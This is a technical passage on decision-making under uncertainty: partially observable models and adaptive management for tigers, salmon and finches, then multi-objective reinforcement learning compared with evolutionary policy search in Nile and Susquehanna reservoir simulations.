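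$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(a,s',o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum predicts where the system has moved, $Z$ corrects the prediction using the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose managers start certain that tigers are present. With protection and no sightings, the probability that tigers are present is still 94% after one year and falls to 53% after ten. If managers survey instead and see no tigers, it falls to 66% after one year and 24% after two.

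Karl Johan Åström proved in 1965 that nothing of use is lost in this summary. A decision depends on the expected reward of each action and on the probabilities of what the manager will observe next, and the belief is enough to calculate both. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation, so the Markov property holds again. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big\{ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o}) \Big\}$$

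where $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief. The equation contains no separate reward for information. A survey is worth its price only if the better choices that follow from it are worth more.

For the tigers, the best policy specifies only how long to protect and how long to survey without a sighting before giving up. Chadès and colleagues advise solving the fully observable version of a problem first. If the same action is best in every state, imperfect monitoring doesn't affect the decision and there is no need to solve the POMDP.

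### Adaptive management as a hidden-model problem

In adaptive management, the hidden quantity is which population model is true. The state becomes a pair $(x,m)$, where $x$ is the visible condition of the resource and $m$ is the true model, which stays the same. An MDP with some visible and some hidden variables is a *mixed-observability MDP*, and one in which only the model is hidden is a *hidden-model MDP*. Williams and Brown (2022), in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, point out that this separation shrinks the belief. With 100 population levels and four models, managers need four probabilities instead of 400. These are the model weights of adaptive management:

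$$b'(m) = \frac{P(x' \mid x,a,m)\,b(m)}{\sum_k P(x' \mid x,a,k)\,b(k)}$$

Managers might have two models of a salmon stock. Under the crowding model, extra spawners interfere with each other, and under the levelling model they don't. Each model starts with a weight of 0.5. The managers let more fish spawn and later count a high return, which had a probability of 0.2 under crowding and 0.6 under levelling. Multiplying these probabilities by the weights gives 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.4, gives new weights of 0.25 for crowding and 0.75 for levelling.

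A low return, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, would have reduced the weight on levelling to one third. Since a high return had an overall chance of 0.4, the expected new weight was $0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.5$, the same as the old one. Managers can expect to learn something, but they can't expect to move towards a particular model. US duck managers revise their model weights this way every year.

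Experts can also supply the models. In a study of the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird, Chadès and colleagues asked four experts how the population would respond to better fire and grazing management, control of feral cats, or nesting boxes. Each expert's answers became one model with a starting weight of 0.25.

If managers also count the population with error, a surprising count can result from either a wrong model or a counting error. Suppose the salmon survey reports the wrong category, high or low, one time in four. A reported high return then has a probability of 0.35 under crowding and 0.55 under levelling, and it raises the weight on levelling only to 0.61.

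### Passive and active learning

Passive and active managers both update the weights when data arrive. They differ in how they plan. A passive manager plans as if today's weights will last forever:

$$V(x,b) = \max_a \Big\{ R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a,b)\,V(x',b) \Big\}$$

Here $P(x' \mid x,a,b)$ is the models' average prediction. An active manager replaces $V(x',b)$ with $V(x',b')$, the value after the weights have changed, and so counts the benefit of future learning. Usage of "passive" and "active" varies, and Williams (2011), in *Passive and active adaptive management*, calls the distinction "somewhat ambiguous". For example, *Knowledge gain or system benefit in environmental decision making?*, by Probert, McDonald-Madden and colleagues, separates a passive manager, who averages over the models, from a "myopic" one, who always plans with the most probable model.

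In an invented salmon fishery, the usual harvest rule yields 10 units a year under either model. A new rule that lets more fish spawn would yield 12 under levelling and 6 under crowding. With equal weights on the two models, the new rule's average yield is 9, so the passive manager keeps the usual rule. Both models make the same prediction for the usual rule, so the weights stay at 0.5 forever, and if levelling is true, the fishery loses 2 units every year.

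The *expected value of perfect information* is the gain from knowing the true model before choosing:

$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_m b(m)\max_a V_m(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_m b(m)V_m(a)$$

If the manager knew the model, they would earn 12 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 11. The value of perfect information is therefore 1 unit a year, or 20 in total at a discount factor of 0.95.

Suppose managers can test the models by giving up 8 units of catch in a single year to let extra fish spawn. We ignore whatever the extra offspring add to later catches.

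| Test | Discount factor | Gain per year | Value today | Worth a cost of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive, result after 4 years | 0.95 | 1 | 16.3 | Yes |
| Conclusive, result after 20 years | 0.95 | 1 | 7.2 | No |
| Conclusive, result after 4 years | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| High return has probability 0.6 or 0.2, after 4 years | 0.95 | 0.2 | 3.3 | No |
| The same, with one survey in four wrong | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | No |

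Delay postpones the gain from a test, which matters most to people who discount heavily. Of the two fishers in the previous section, the one with loans has a discount factor of 0.7 and the one with an heir has a discount factor of 0.95. Although both care only about the catch, the fisher with loans would reject a test that the fisher with an heir would accept.

Noise works differently because it can keep a test from changing the managers' decision. The new rule beats the usual one only if the weight on levelling exceeds two thirds. A high return raises the weight to 0.75, at which the new rule yields 10.5 on average, 0.5 more than the usual rule. A high return has probability 0.4, so the expected gain is 0.2 a year. With the unreliable survey, a high report raises the weight only to 0.61, so managers keep the usual rule whatever the survey shows and the test is worthless. Two independent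 high reports would raise the weight to 0.71, so a series of tests can have value even when a single one has none. These figures assume that managers stick with the rule they choose after the test. If they could switch later, they would learn more by watching the new rule in operation, which would add a little to the test's value.

As Williams and Brown argued in their paper on double-loop learning, deciding between models that lead to the same strategy has little practical value, even if ecologists care a great deal which model is right.

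Calculations of the value of information often assume that managers remove the uncertainty before they manage, and Chadès and colleagues note that these calculations often ignore the time and cost of doing so. In a POMDP, managers can pay for information at any step, so the solution accounts for both the time and the cost. Pascal, Adams and colleagues, in *Planning research and development in poor data and urgent decision-making contexts*, applied the method to funding for technologies that might help the Great Barrier Reef. Reducing uncertainty improved outcomes by 20% on average. The adaptive strategy did better than non-adaptive ones in 70% of the simulated scenarios, with an average gain of 11%, but had no advantage in the other 30%.

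In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, the legal scholar Holly Doremus concludes that agencies should analyse the prospects for learning and its value before committing to adaptive management. This seems right, though the list of models used limits the quality of the analysis.

Most formal programmes plan passively. *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources* (2016) gives the usual reason, which is that active optimisation takes too much computation. It also suggests that experienced managers may intuitively account for the benefits of learning. Field records can seldom confirm this because they lack a comparison.

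### When objectives disagree about an experiment

The value of information depends on what people want to do with it. Suppose the extra spawners also feed bears, so the new rule adds 3 units of wildlife benefit a year under either model. Someone who cares only about bears wants the new rule regardless and would pay nothing to learn which model is true. For a council that weights the two objectives, the result depends on the weights:

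| Weight on catch | Best rule without a test | Value of a conclusive answer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | New | 0 |
| 0.5 | New | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | Tie | 1.125 |
| 1 | Usual | 1 |

Information is most valuable when the best options are nearly tied, and whether they are depends on how the objectives are weighted. A council that disagrees about the weights may therefore also disagree about whether an experiment is worthwhile, even if everyone accepts the same models and probabilities. The experiment also affects the parties unevenly, since in the test year the fishers lose catch while the bears get extra fish.

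Probert and colleagues suggest making knowledge an objective in its own right. At the end of a project, their "experimental learning" policy scores

$$\theta \times \text{average growth rate} + (1-\theta)\sum_m b(m)\ln b(m)$$

The second term is zero when one model is certain and lowest when all are equally probable. With $\theta = 1$ the policy is ordinary active learning, and with $\theta = 0$ managers pursue knowledge alone, which suits a site set aside for experiments. Elsewhere, the weighted objective has the usual problem of weighted sums, since growth and knowledge have no common unit. It also rewards managers for distinguishing between models that lead to the same action. Probert and colleagues left comparing the policies in simulation to future work.

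### Solving the problem

A belief can take infinitely many values, so an analyst can't list them all like reservoir levels. In the 1970s, Edward Sondik and Richard Smallwood found a way around this by evaluating complete plans, each of which specifies the first action and what to do after every possible observation. One such plan for the tigers begins with protection and is worth 1,400 if they are extant and −115 if they are extinct. If the probability that they are extant is 80%, the plan is worth the weighted average, 1,097.

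The value of each plan is a straight line when plotted against the belief, and the best achievable value at any belief is the height of the highest line there. The numbers that define a line are called an *α-vector*. The tiger problem needs only 13 α-vectors.

Finding the right plans is difficult. With three actions and two observations, there are 2,187 possible plans for three years and about $6 \times 10^{14}$ for five. Williams and Brown (2022), summarising the theory, report that POMDPs with a fixed end date belong to a class of problems that computer scientists consider at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and that no algorithm can always find an exact answer for those without an end date.

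Analysts therefore approximate, most simply by laying a grid over the beliefs. With steps of 0.1, the grid has 11 points for two hidden states, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Most of these points are beliefs that no sequence of actions and observations could produce. *Point-based solvers* save work by simulating the system, collecting the beliefs that occur and improving the plans only at those beliefs. One of them, SARSOP, won a planning competition in 2011 and is available in R, a statistical language that many ecologists use.

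Continuous quantities such as fish biomass need a further approximation. *Density projection* replaces each updated belief with the closest member of a standard family of distributions, so the computer tracks only a few parameters, such as a mean and a spread.

### Policies that managers can read

A solver's output can be too complicated to use. The finch problem has only two population states, four experts and four actions, but Chadès and colleagues report a solution with 18,815 α-vectors. A flow chart of that solution would have thousands of boxes.

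*K-N-MOMDPs* (Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that limit a policy to $K$ visible states and $N$ α-vectors. The algorithms merge visible states that have similar values and the same prescribed actions, then choose a small set of vectors to minimize the loss in value. Reducing a finch management policy from 11,644 vectors to six preserved at least 98% of its value when all four experts were equally credible at the start.

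Under the short policy, managers begin with fire and grazing if the finches' chances of persistence are low. If the chances improve, managers continue, and if the chances later fall again, they provide nesting boxes. If fire and grazing bring no improvement, managers control feral cats, and if that fails too, they return to fire and grazing.

The other test involved releasing sterile mosquitoes to prevent dengue fever. The original model had 100 levels of mosquito abundance and four possible values for an unknown population parameter. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues reduced the 100 levels to eight and kept about 91% of the value. Performance dropped with fewer than eight levels.

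These results suggest that much of the complexity in optimal policies has little practical benefit. But the algorithms must start from a solution to the full problem, and Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues say the algorithms work only for relatively small problems. The researchers had not yet checked with managers whether the short policies are easier to understand.

### Several objectives and hidden states together

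With several objectives, each plan needs a value for every combination of objective and hidden state. If $\alpha_i(m)$ is the plan's value for objective $i$ under model $m$, its weighted score is

$$\sum_i \sum_m w_i\, b(m)\, \alpha_i(m)$$

Weights on objectives and probabilities of models enter the value calculation in the same way. Roijers and colleagues credit White and Kim with using this similarity in 1980 to convert a multi-objective MDP into a POMDP. The conversion treats the objective that counts as a hidden state and the weights as its probabilities. It works in only one direction because observations change beliefs but not weights. Hayes and colleagues describe a more recent technique that reuses earlier calculations to speed up both finding convex hulls and solving POMDPs.

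All of this theory depends on weighted sums, so it misses balanced policies like harvest policy B. It also complicates offering a council a set of policies to choose from, because the best policies now depend on the belief as well as the weights and can change after every survey.

### When every model is wrong

Bayes' rule compares candidate models only with each other. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and the observed count had a probability of 1% under one and 0.1% under the other. The first model's weight rises to 91%, although it would be more sensible to doubt both. Managers who look only at the weights could mistake this for rapid learning.

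The remedy begins with checking how well the models predict in absolute terms. In their double-loop paper, Williams and Brown treat a continuing mismatch between predictions and data as a sign that the right model is missing. Their example is grassland restoration in the United States, where controlled fires failed to kill invading junipers because the prevailing models had the wrong threshold. Data from fire physics showed how intense the fires had to be, and hotter fires then worked. Williams and Brown consider it an open question how large a mismatch should prompt a search for new models and how much weight a new model should get.

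A changing climate causes a different problem, because a model can be right for decades and then stop being right. Suppose that for ten years every count is three times as probable under one of two models, and then the system changes and every count favours the other by the same factor. With ordinary updating, the models' weights take ten more years to become equal again. If managers instead allow for a 5% chance each year that the true model switches, the old model's weight falls below one half after the third contrary count. Williams and Brown (2022) show how to include such switches in the Bellman equation, though the method can still only account for switches to models on the list.

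Robust methods protect against the worst model instead of averaging over all models. *Robust Policy Selection and Harvest Risk Quantification for Natural Resources Management* (2022) treats harvesting as a game against nature and derives formulas for cautious harvest rates when the initial size of the resource in each area is uncertain. Such caution can discourage learning. In the salmon example, the worst case is that crowding is true and the test loses 8 units only to confirm the usual rule, so a manager who looked only at the worst case would never run the test. Robust methods also need someone to specify the range of possibilities, though a range can be easier to defend than a short list.

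Chapman and colleagues hope that model-free learning can avoid the risks of relying on the best-fitting model from a list, but it moves the assumptions into the simulator. The agent must also handle hidden states, either by remembering past observations, which partly substitutes for tracking a belief about the state, or by treating each observation as the true state.

Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied learners of the second kind mathematically. In a simulated harvesting task, agents that saw the state of the resource only partially could learn better behaviour, and learn it faster, than agents that saw it fully. To get these good outcomes, these agents often had to explore more and give less weight to future rewards. The results apply to simple learners and don't justify cutting monitoring budgets. A decision maker who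 uses a correct belief can ignore extra information, so free information can't make the best achievable result worse.

None of these methods helps if managers have chosen the wrong actions, measurements or goals. Double-loop learning, the slower cycle described earlier, lets them reconsider those choices. Williams and Brown suggest that an action managers never choose may not belong on the list, and that a measurement that never affects a decision may not be worth paying for. Monitoring can also reveal something that nobody thought to model. When conservationists monitored a reintroduced population of the hihi, a New Zealand forest bird, they discovered that nest mites and fungal spores were killing birds, and they changed both the treatment and the monitoring.

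Objectives are harder to revise from evidence than models are. Williams and Brown describe a procedure, published by Williams in 2012, that weights each candidate objective and updates the weights with monitoring data, much as model weights are updated. The procedure requires assuming a statistical link between the objectives and the models. Without that link, a fish count can't show whether people should care more about catch or about bears. Williams and Brown also recommend surveying stakeholders, which addresses that question more directly.

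Managers may also change a goal because they missed it. Williams and Brown suggest writing down a range of alternative objectives at the beginning. This makes later changes easier to judge and lets managers check in advance which experiments would still be useful if their priorities changed. In the salmon example, a council that expects its weight on catch to fall from 1 to 0.4 should think carefully before paying for the test, because the answer may no longer affect its choice by the time the offspring return.

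## Simulation experiments on river reservoirs

Reservoirs are the most developed test case for multi-objective methods, largely because the core of the model is bookkeeping. Biologists argue about how a salmon stock responds to extra spawners, but everyone agrees on what happens to the volume in a reservoir when a dam releases water. If $v_t$ is the volume stored at the start of step $t$, then

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + q_{t+1} - r_{t+1}$$

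Here $r_{t+1}$ is the release during the step and $q_{t+1}$ is the net inflow, which is river flow plus rain, minus evaporation and seepage. A reservoir that starts the month with 100 million cubic metres, gains 20 million and releases 30 million ends it with 90 million. In *MORL4Water*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) use this mass-balance equation to simulate two rivers, and compare reinforcement learning with a specialised water-engineering method on both.

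Most of the uncertainty in a reservoir is in the inflow, and many rivers have decades of flow records. The operator controls the release directly, within limits set by the gates, the stored volume and the regulator. Dams also have many users with conflicting needs. Their operators can make thousands of decisions a year, compared with one for a fishery with annual quotas.

The main difficulty is the size of the problem, as it was for Walters and Hilborn's salmon model. With four reservoirs, ten storage levels and ten possible releases at each, and twelve months, a full table of values has 1.2 billion entries. Dynamic programming has to recompute the table for every set of weights on the objectives.

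Andrea Castelletti, Francesca Pianosi and Marcello Restelli reduced this work in 2012 with a version of *fitted Q-iteration*, which they applied to the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam. Fitted Q-iteration starts from a fixed collection of recorded or simulated steps. It calculates the same target value as Q-learning for each step, fits a regression to these targets, and repeats the process with the improved estimates. The regression estimates values for states missing from the data, so the planner doesn't need a complete table. As *MORSE* (2025) explains, the multi-objective version includes the weights in the state. A single training run then covers every set of weights, but it can find only policies on the convex hull.

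### Evolving a release rule

Matteo Giuliani, Castelletti and colleagues took a different approach in 2016 with evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search (EMODPS), which doesn't estimate the value of any state. The planner writes the release as a formula with adjustable parameters and searches for parameters that work well. A common choice is a sum of bell-shaped curves, called radial basis functions:

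$$r(x) = \sum_k w_k \exp\Big(-\sum_j \frac{(x_j - c_{kj})^2}{b_{kj}^2}\Big)$$

The inputs $x_j$ are quantities such as storage and the time of year. Each curve has a height $w_k$, a centre $c_{kj}$ and a width $b_{kj}$. For example, a rule with a single curve of height 0.8 and width 0.2, centred at 90% full, releases 80% of the maximum when the reservoir is 90% full, 29% when it is 70% full and almost nothing when it is half full. Adding more curves allows more complicated rules.

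The search then works as follows:

1. Generate a population of rules with random parameters.
2. Run each rule through the whole simulation and record its result on every objective.
3. Keep mainly the rules that no other rule dominates.
4. Combine and randomly alter the parameters of the survivors to make new rules.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Osika and colleagues used the search algorithm ε-NSGAII for this. It divides the space of objective values into small boxes and keeps at most one rule per box, so that the rules it keeps are spread out.

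EMODPS compares complete policies, so it avoids Q-learning's mistake in the Space Traders delivery problem and can keep a balanced policy like harvest policy B. It also doesn't need credit assignment, since it doesn't have to work out which release caused a shortage. But it ignores useful information. A 20-year simulation with 240 monthly decisions gives the search only one result per objective, which doesn't show which months went badly. EMODPS also can't find a policy that the chosen formula can't express.

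### Three reinforcement learning methods

Osika and colleagues tested three algorithms against EMODPS. The first was GPI-LS (generalised policy improvement with linear support), which Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) designed to find the convex hull with as little training as possible in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*. It looks for *corner weights*, the weights at which the best of the known policies changes.

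In the fishery example, GPI-LS would first learn policy A, which is best when only income matters, and policy C, which is best when only birds matter. A and C tie when the weight on income is 0.5, so the next corner is there. The algorithm can ignore the weights between corners because the largest possible improvement is always at a corner.

When there are several corners, GPI-LS estimates how much it could gain at each by combining the policies it already has. If $\mathbf{q}^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the vector of returns from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, the combined policy is

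$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s;\mathbf{w}) = \arg\max_a \max_{\pi} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

In each state, the combined policy takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of the known policies. If the value estimates are correct, it is at least as good as each known policy. The algorithm trains next at the corner where combining the policies brings the largest gain.

In the fishery, training at 0.5 produces nothing better than A and C, so the algorithm stops without returning B. If B yielded 5.5 of each benefit instead of 4.5, the algorithm would find it and then test new corners at 0.45 and 0.55. Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI-LS finds the complete convex hull in a finite number of rounds, provided each round of training finds the best policy for its weights, a condition that is hard to meet in a large river simulation.

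Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), by Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), train a single neural network to reproduce past results on request. Suppose a three-month simulation earns monthly rewards of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0) for power and fish. PCN records that the first action, with three months left, led to a total of (9, 3). The second, with two months left, led to (6, 2), and the third, with one month left, led to (4, 0). The network learns to predict the action from the state, the time left and the total that followed. A manager can then request a total, and the network chooses the action most likely to achieve it. To improve, PCN keeps experience from different parts of the trade-off and gradually sets better target totals.

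PCN doesn't use weights, so it can find policies like B. However, it assumes that the same actions always lead to the same results. If inflows vary, a reckless release may bring a high total only because heavy rain followed, and the network may learn to repeat it in a dry year.

CAPQL, or Concave-Augmented Pareto Q-Learning, comes from Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. It also trains one network for all trade-offs, but the user enters weights instead of a desired total. For each state and set of weights, it looks for a policy that maximises

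$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})\big] + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w}))$$

The entropy $H$ measures how random the policy is, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. Like the entropy term in constrained MDPs, the bonus makes the policy shift gradually from A to C instead of jumping.

But the resulting policies are random, which dam operators may not want. Reymond and colleagues point out that nobody running a hydroelectric plant wants a policy that might randomly drain the reservoir, even if it is optimal on average.

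### Scores for sets of policies

Each of these methods returns a set of policies, so comparing them requires a score for a whole set. Osika and colleagues used four:

- *Hypervolume* is the volume of objective space that the set dominates, measured from a reference point that represents poor results on every objective.
- *Expected utility* is the average score a user would get by picking the best policy in the set for their weights, if the weights are drawn at random: $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[\max_{\pi} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}]$.
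- *Cardinality* is the number of policies in the set.
- *Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. The usual formula sorts the policies on each objective, adds up the squared gaps and divides by one less than the number of policies. Lower is better.

For the fishery, with a reference point of −1 on both objectives and all weights equally likely, the scores are:

| Set | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cardinality | Sparsity |
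|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 21 | 7.5 | 2 | 200 |
| A, B and C | 41.25 | 7.5 | 3 | 50.5 |
| Ten near-copies of A | about 11 | about 5 | 10 | near 0 |

Adding B nearly doubles the hypervolume but leaves expected utility unchanged, because no user with fixed weights would pick B. Ten near-copies of A have the best cardinality and sparsity, although they offer no real choice. Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026), in *Momba*, leave sparsity out of their comparisons because clustered policies can score perfectly on it.

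Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. If it is measured from zero instead of −1, A and C together have a hypervolume of zero. Reymond and colleagues warn that with many objectives, adding or removing a single extreme policy can change the hypervolume enormously. They prefer to measure the distance to the true Pareto front, but nobody knows the true front for a real river. Osika and colleagues therefore report hypervolume as a percentage of what EMODPS achieved, so 100% means the same hypervolume as EMODPS, which may itself be far from optimal.

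### The Nile and the Susquehanna

The Nile simulation covers four dams: the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam (GERD), Roseires and Sennar in Sudan, and the High Aswan Dam in Egypt. The policy sets the release from every dam each month for 20 years, or 240 decisions in total, based on the four storage levels and the month. The four objectives are to reduce irrigation shortages in Egypt and in Sudan, to keep the water behind the High Aswan Dam high enough to generate power, and to produce electricity at the GERD. Egypt fears that the GERD will reduce its water supply, while Ethiopia wants the dam for economic development.

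The other simulation covers the Conowingo Dam on the Susquehanna River in the eastern United States. Every four hours for a year, or 2,190 times, the policy divides the release among Baltimore, the town of Chester, a nuclear power plant and the river downstream. Its six objectives are reliable water for each of the three users, hydropower revenue, minimum flows to protect fish, and a lake level high enough for recreation on summer weekends. A nearby pumped-storage plant, which moves water between its own reservoir and Conowingo's, follows a fixed weekly schedule.

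Osika and colleagues trained each algorithm for 48 hours on the same type of hardware and repeated this with five random seeds. The averages were:

| River | Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Policies | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nile | EMODPS | 100% | 61.6 | 845 | 1.2 |
| Nile | GPI-LS | 90% | 58.7 | 28 | 568.7 |
| Nile | PCN | 28% | 28.4 | 52 | 60.6 |
| Nile | CAPQL | 20% | 28.5 | 31 | 262.1 |
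| Susquehanna | EMODPS | 100% | 1,012 | 969 | 1,672 |
| Susquehanna | GPI-LS | 18% | 610 | 90 | 15,315 |
| Susquehanna | PCN | 0.2% | 624 | 58 | 8,159 |
| Susquehanna | CAPQL | 3% | 989 | 68 | 1,673 |

In the Nile simulation, EMODPS achieved most of its hypervolume within an hour, and GPI-LS came close within a few hours. PCN began to improve only after about 20 hours, and CAPQL never stabilized.

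Osika and colleagues also measured how much the policy sets differed between seeds. On the Nile, the average distance from a policy in one set to the nearest policy in another was 0.13 for EMODPS, 0.14 for GPI-LS, 0.20 for CAPQL and 0.25 for PCN. An agency that ran PCN only once could therefore miss a large part of the available trade-offs.

On the Susquehanna, every reinforcement learning method fell far behind EMODPS in hypervolume. Hypervolume percentages exaggerate the difference between policies because volume shrinks quickly as objectives are added. A box whose sides are all 75% as long has 32% of the volume in four dimensions and 18% in six. But there is a real gap, since GPI-LS also reached only 60% of EMODPS's expected utility. Its restriction to the convex hull can't explain that result, because expected utility counts only what users with fixed weights would choose, and a complete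 convex hull has the highest possible score. GPI-LS must have failed to find the best policies for many of the weights.

One possible reason is that the policy lacks relevant information. As Osika and colleagues describe it, the Susquehanna state contains only the water level and the hour of the day. The recreation objective also depends on whether it is a summer weekend, which the policy can't observe, so the Markov property doesn't hold. This could harm EMODPS less than methods that estimate the value of each state, because EMODPS uses only the final results. Osika and colleagues took this state definition from an earlier simulation by water engineers and did not test alternatives.

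The 48-hour limit on training gives every method equal time but not an equal amount of simulated experience. Štafa and colleagues found GPI-LS very slow on robot tasks, where 300,000 steps took more than 120 hours. That many steps would cover 1,250 complete simulations of the Nile but only 137 of the Susquehanna.

An earlier experiment also suggests that the amount of training matters. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same methods on the Nile alone. Each reinforcement learning method trained for 200,000 steps, while EMODPS used up to 4.8 million (20,000 simulations of up to 240 steps each). GPI-LS reached 68% of EMODPS's hypervolume, PCN 10% and CAPQL 1%. All three did much better in the 2026 study, while EMODPS's performance hardly changed. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from shorter training,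 although other settings may also have changed.

### Why CAPQL's scores disagree

On the Susquehanna, CAPQL had 3% of EMODPS's hypervolume but 98% of its expected utility. Osika and colleagues found that CAPQL did well on every objective except recreation.

Suppose two policies both score the maximum of 1 on five objectives, but the first scores 1 on the sixth and the second scores 0.03. Hypervolume multiplies the scores, so the second policy's hypervolume, measured from zero, is 3% of the first's. Its expected utility is 84% of the first's because expected utility averages the scores.

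The scale of the objectives may explain the rest. Recreation counts only on summer weekends, while water supply counts all year, so recreation may contribute little to a weighted sum even with an equal weight. Osika and colleagues likewise suspect that one objective dominated the others.

The two scores rank the methods differently. GPI-LS had six times CAPQL's hypervolume but much lower expected utility. Osika and colleagues consider expected utility more informative, because irrelevant extreme policies can inflate hypervolume. Their view is reasonable if the weights and scales reflect what users want. But a boat owner at Conowingo would get little from a set of policies that neglects recreation, and an expected utility of 989 does not reveal that neglect. Osika and colleagues found it by plotting each policy's result on every objective, which any agency choosing between methods should also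 do.

### How many policies a negotiator needs

In the Nile simulations, GPI-LS covered much the same range of trade-offs as EMODPS with 28 policies instead of 845. Osika and colleagues suggest that the smaller set could make choosing easier. Negotiators from Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia could review 28 options in an afternoon and ask their engineers about each one. Many of the 845 policies probably differ by less than the error in the inflow data.

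A short list also has disadvantages. The 28 policies are far apart, so a compromise that all three countries would accept may lie between two of them. GPI-LS would also leave out a balanced policy like B.

An analyst can shorten a list of 845 policies by grouping similar ones or dropping those that no country would accept, but can't recover policies that the algorithm never found. It may therefore be best to compute a large set and show the negotiators a small selection, with more options near any policy that interests them. Someone would have to make that selection, and the three countries might not trust the same person to do it.

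### Comparisons with dynamic programming and existing operation

Other recent experiments compare reinforcement learning with the best achievable result, simple rules or operators' actual decisions. Most combine the objectives into one reward, so they test how well the agent optimises that reward but not how well it covers the trade-offs between objectives.

*Improved Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Optimization Operation of Cascade Reservoir System* (2025) compares stochastic dynamic programming with ordinary Q-learning and a faster version of Q-learning on four reservoirs on the upper Yangtze. The faster version searches only a narrow range of releases because, under certain assumptions, a reservoir with more water should never release less to local users.

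| Method | Computing time for one simulated year | Largest difference from dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dynamic programming | 4,109 seconds | – |
| Q-learning | 53 seconds | 5.7% |
| Faster Q-learning | 2 seconds | 9.9% |

The times are for one level of storage detail, and the largest differences occurred at another. This is a fair test of Q-learning as an approximation because all three methods solve the same simplified model. However, it adds hydropower and local water supply with equal weights, so it does not cover other trade-offs.

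*State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses dynamic programming in a similar way for a pumped-storage plant that buys and sells electricity. The simulated reservoir is small enough for dynamic programming to calculate the maximum profit. The experiment changes only what the agent observes and keeps the physics and the possible actions fixed. The Susquehanna simulation still needs this kind of test.

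Simple rules are a weaker standard. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to run a simulated dam using Proximal Policy Optimization, a common deep reinforcement learning method. In 13 one-year tests, the agent did better than four rules and avoided overflows much more effectively. But the rules released a random amount, the middle of the possible range, the maximum, or an average of recent demand. None depended on the water level, which any real operator would consider.

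Comparing an agent with a reservoir's historical operation is more realistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management* (2025) examines the Baba dam in Ecuador, which generates power and sends water to a larger hydropower plant. Every hour, a reinforcement learning agent set the turbine output and how far to open a spillway gate. Over ten years of simulated operation, it earned up to 9.43% more than the operators had and reduced peak uncontrolled spills by up to 9%.

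Part of this gain may come from errors in the simulator, which relies on a neural network trained on past operation. The agent could exploit those errors, especially when it runs the dam in ways the operators never tried. The researchers also had no direct measurements of inflow, so they calculated it from changes in storage and measured outflows. A trial on the real dam, even for a few months, would be much stronger evidence.

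Reinforcement learning has also outperformed evolutionary search in some studies. *Multiobjective Hydropower Reservoir Operation Optimization with Transformer-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its agent adapted to new conditions better than two general-purpose evolutionary algorithms. *Reinforcement learning for decision-making under deep uncertainty* compared the two approaches on two hypothetical problems. Reinforcement learning was more efficient and performed better when model parameters were uncertain, while evolutionary search performed better when the objectives were uncertain. These results don't contradict those of Osika and colleagues, because the tasks and competing methods were different.

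### What the simulations leave open

Newer algorithms might close the gap with EMODPS. Štafa and colleagues kept CAPQL's basic method but gave it a more modern neural network and changed how it learns values. On seven robot-control tasks, its hypervolume rose by about 132% and its expected utility by about 35%. Six of the tasks had two objectives and one had three, so it is unclear how much these changes would help on a river with six. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single model on data from several robot tasks and adapted it to new ones with few examples, but they did not test it on rivers either. Osika and colleagues say they did not intend to produce a definitive ranking, and have published their simulators so that others can test new methods.

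Even if one method clearly outperformed the others in simulation, it would only be shown to be best for the simulated river. The mass-balance equation is reliable, but future inflows, demand and electricity prices are uncertain, and a policy fitted to past flows may do badly in a warmer climate. Osika and colleagues leave climate scenarios to future work. *Learning Multi-Agent Reservoir Cooperative Operations Over Multi-Relational Directed Acyclic Graph* (2026), which presents a method for coordinating several reservoirs, also acknowledges that the method has not yet been validated on a real system.

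The simulations also leave out most of the biology. On the Susquehanna, the environmental score measures how far flows fall below the legal minimum, and the model does not simulate fish populations. A policy could therefore score perfectly even if fish declined because the water was too warm. The experiments test how methods handle many objectives, but hardly test delayed feedback. A release in March can affect storage for months or longer, but the simulation includes no biological response with a long delay, such as a change in a salmon run four years later.

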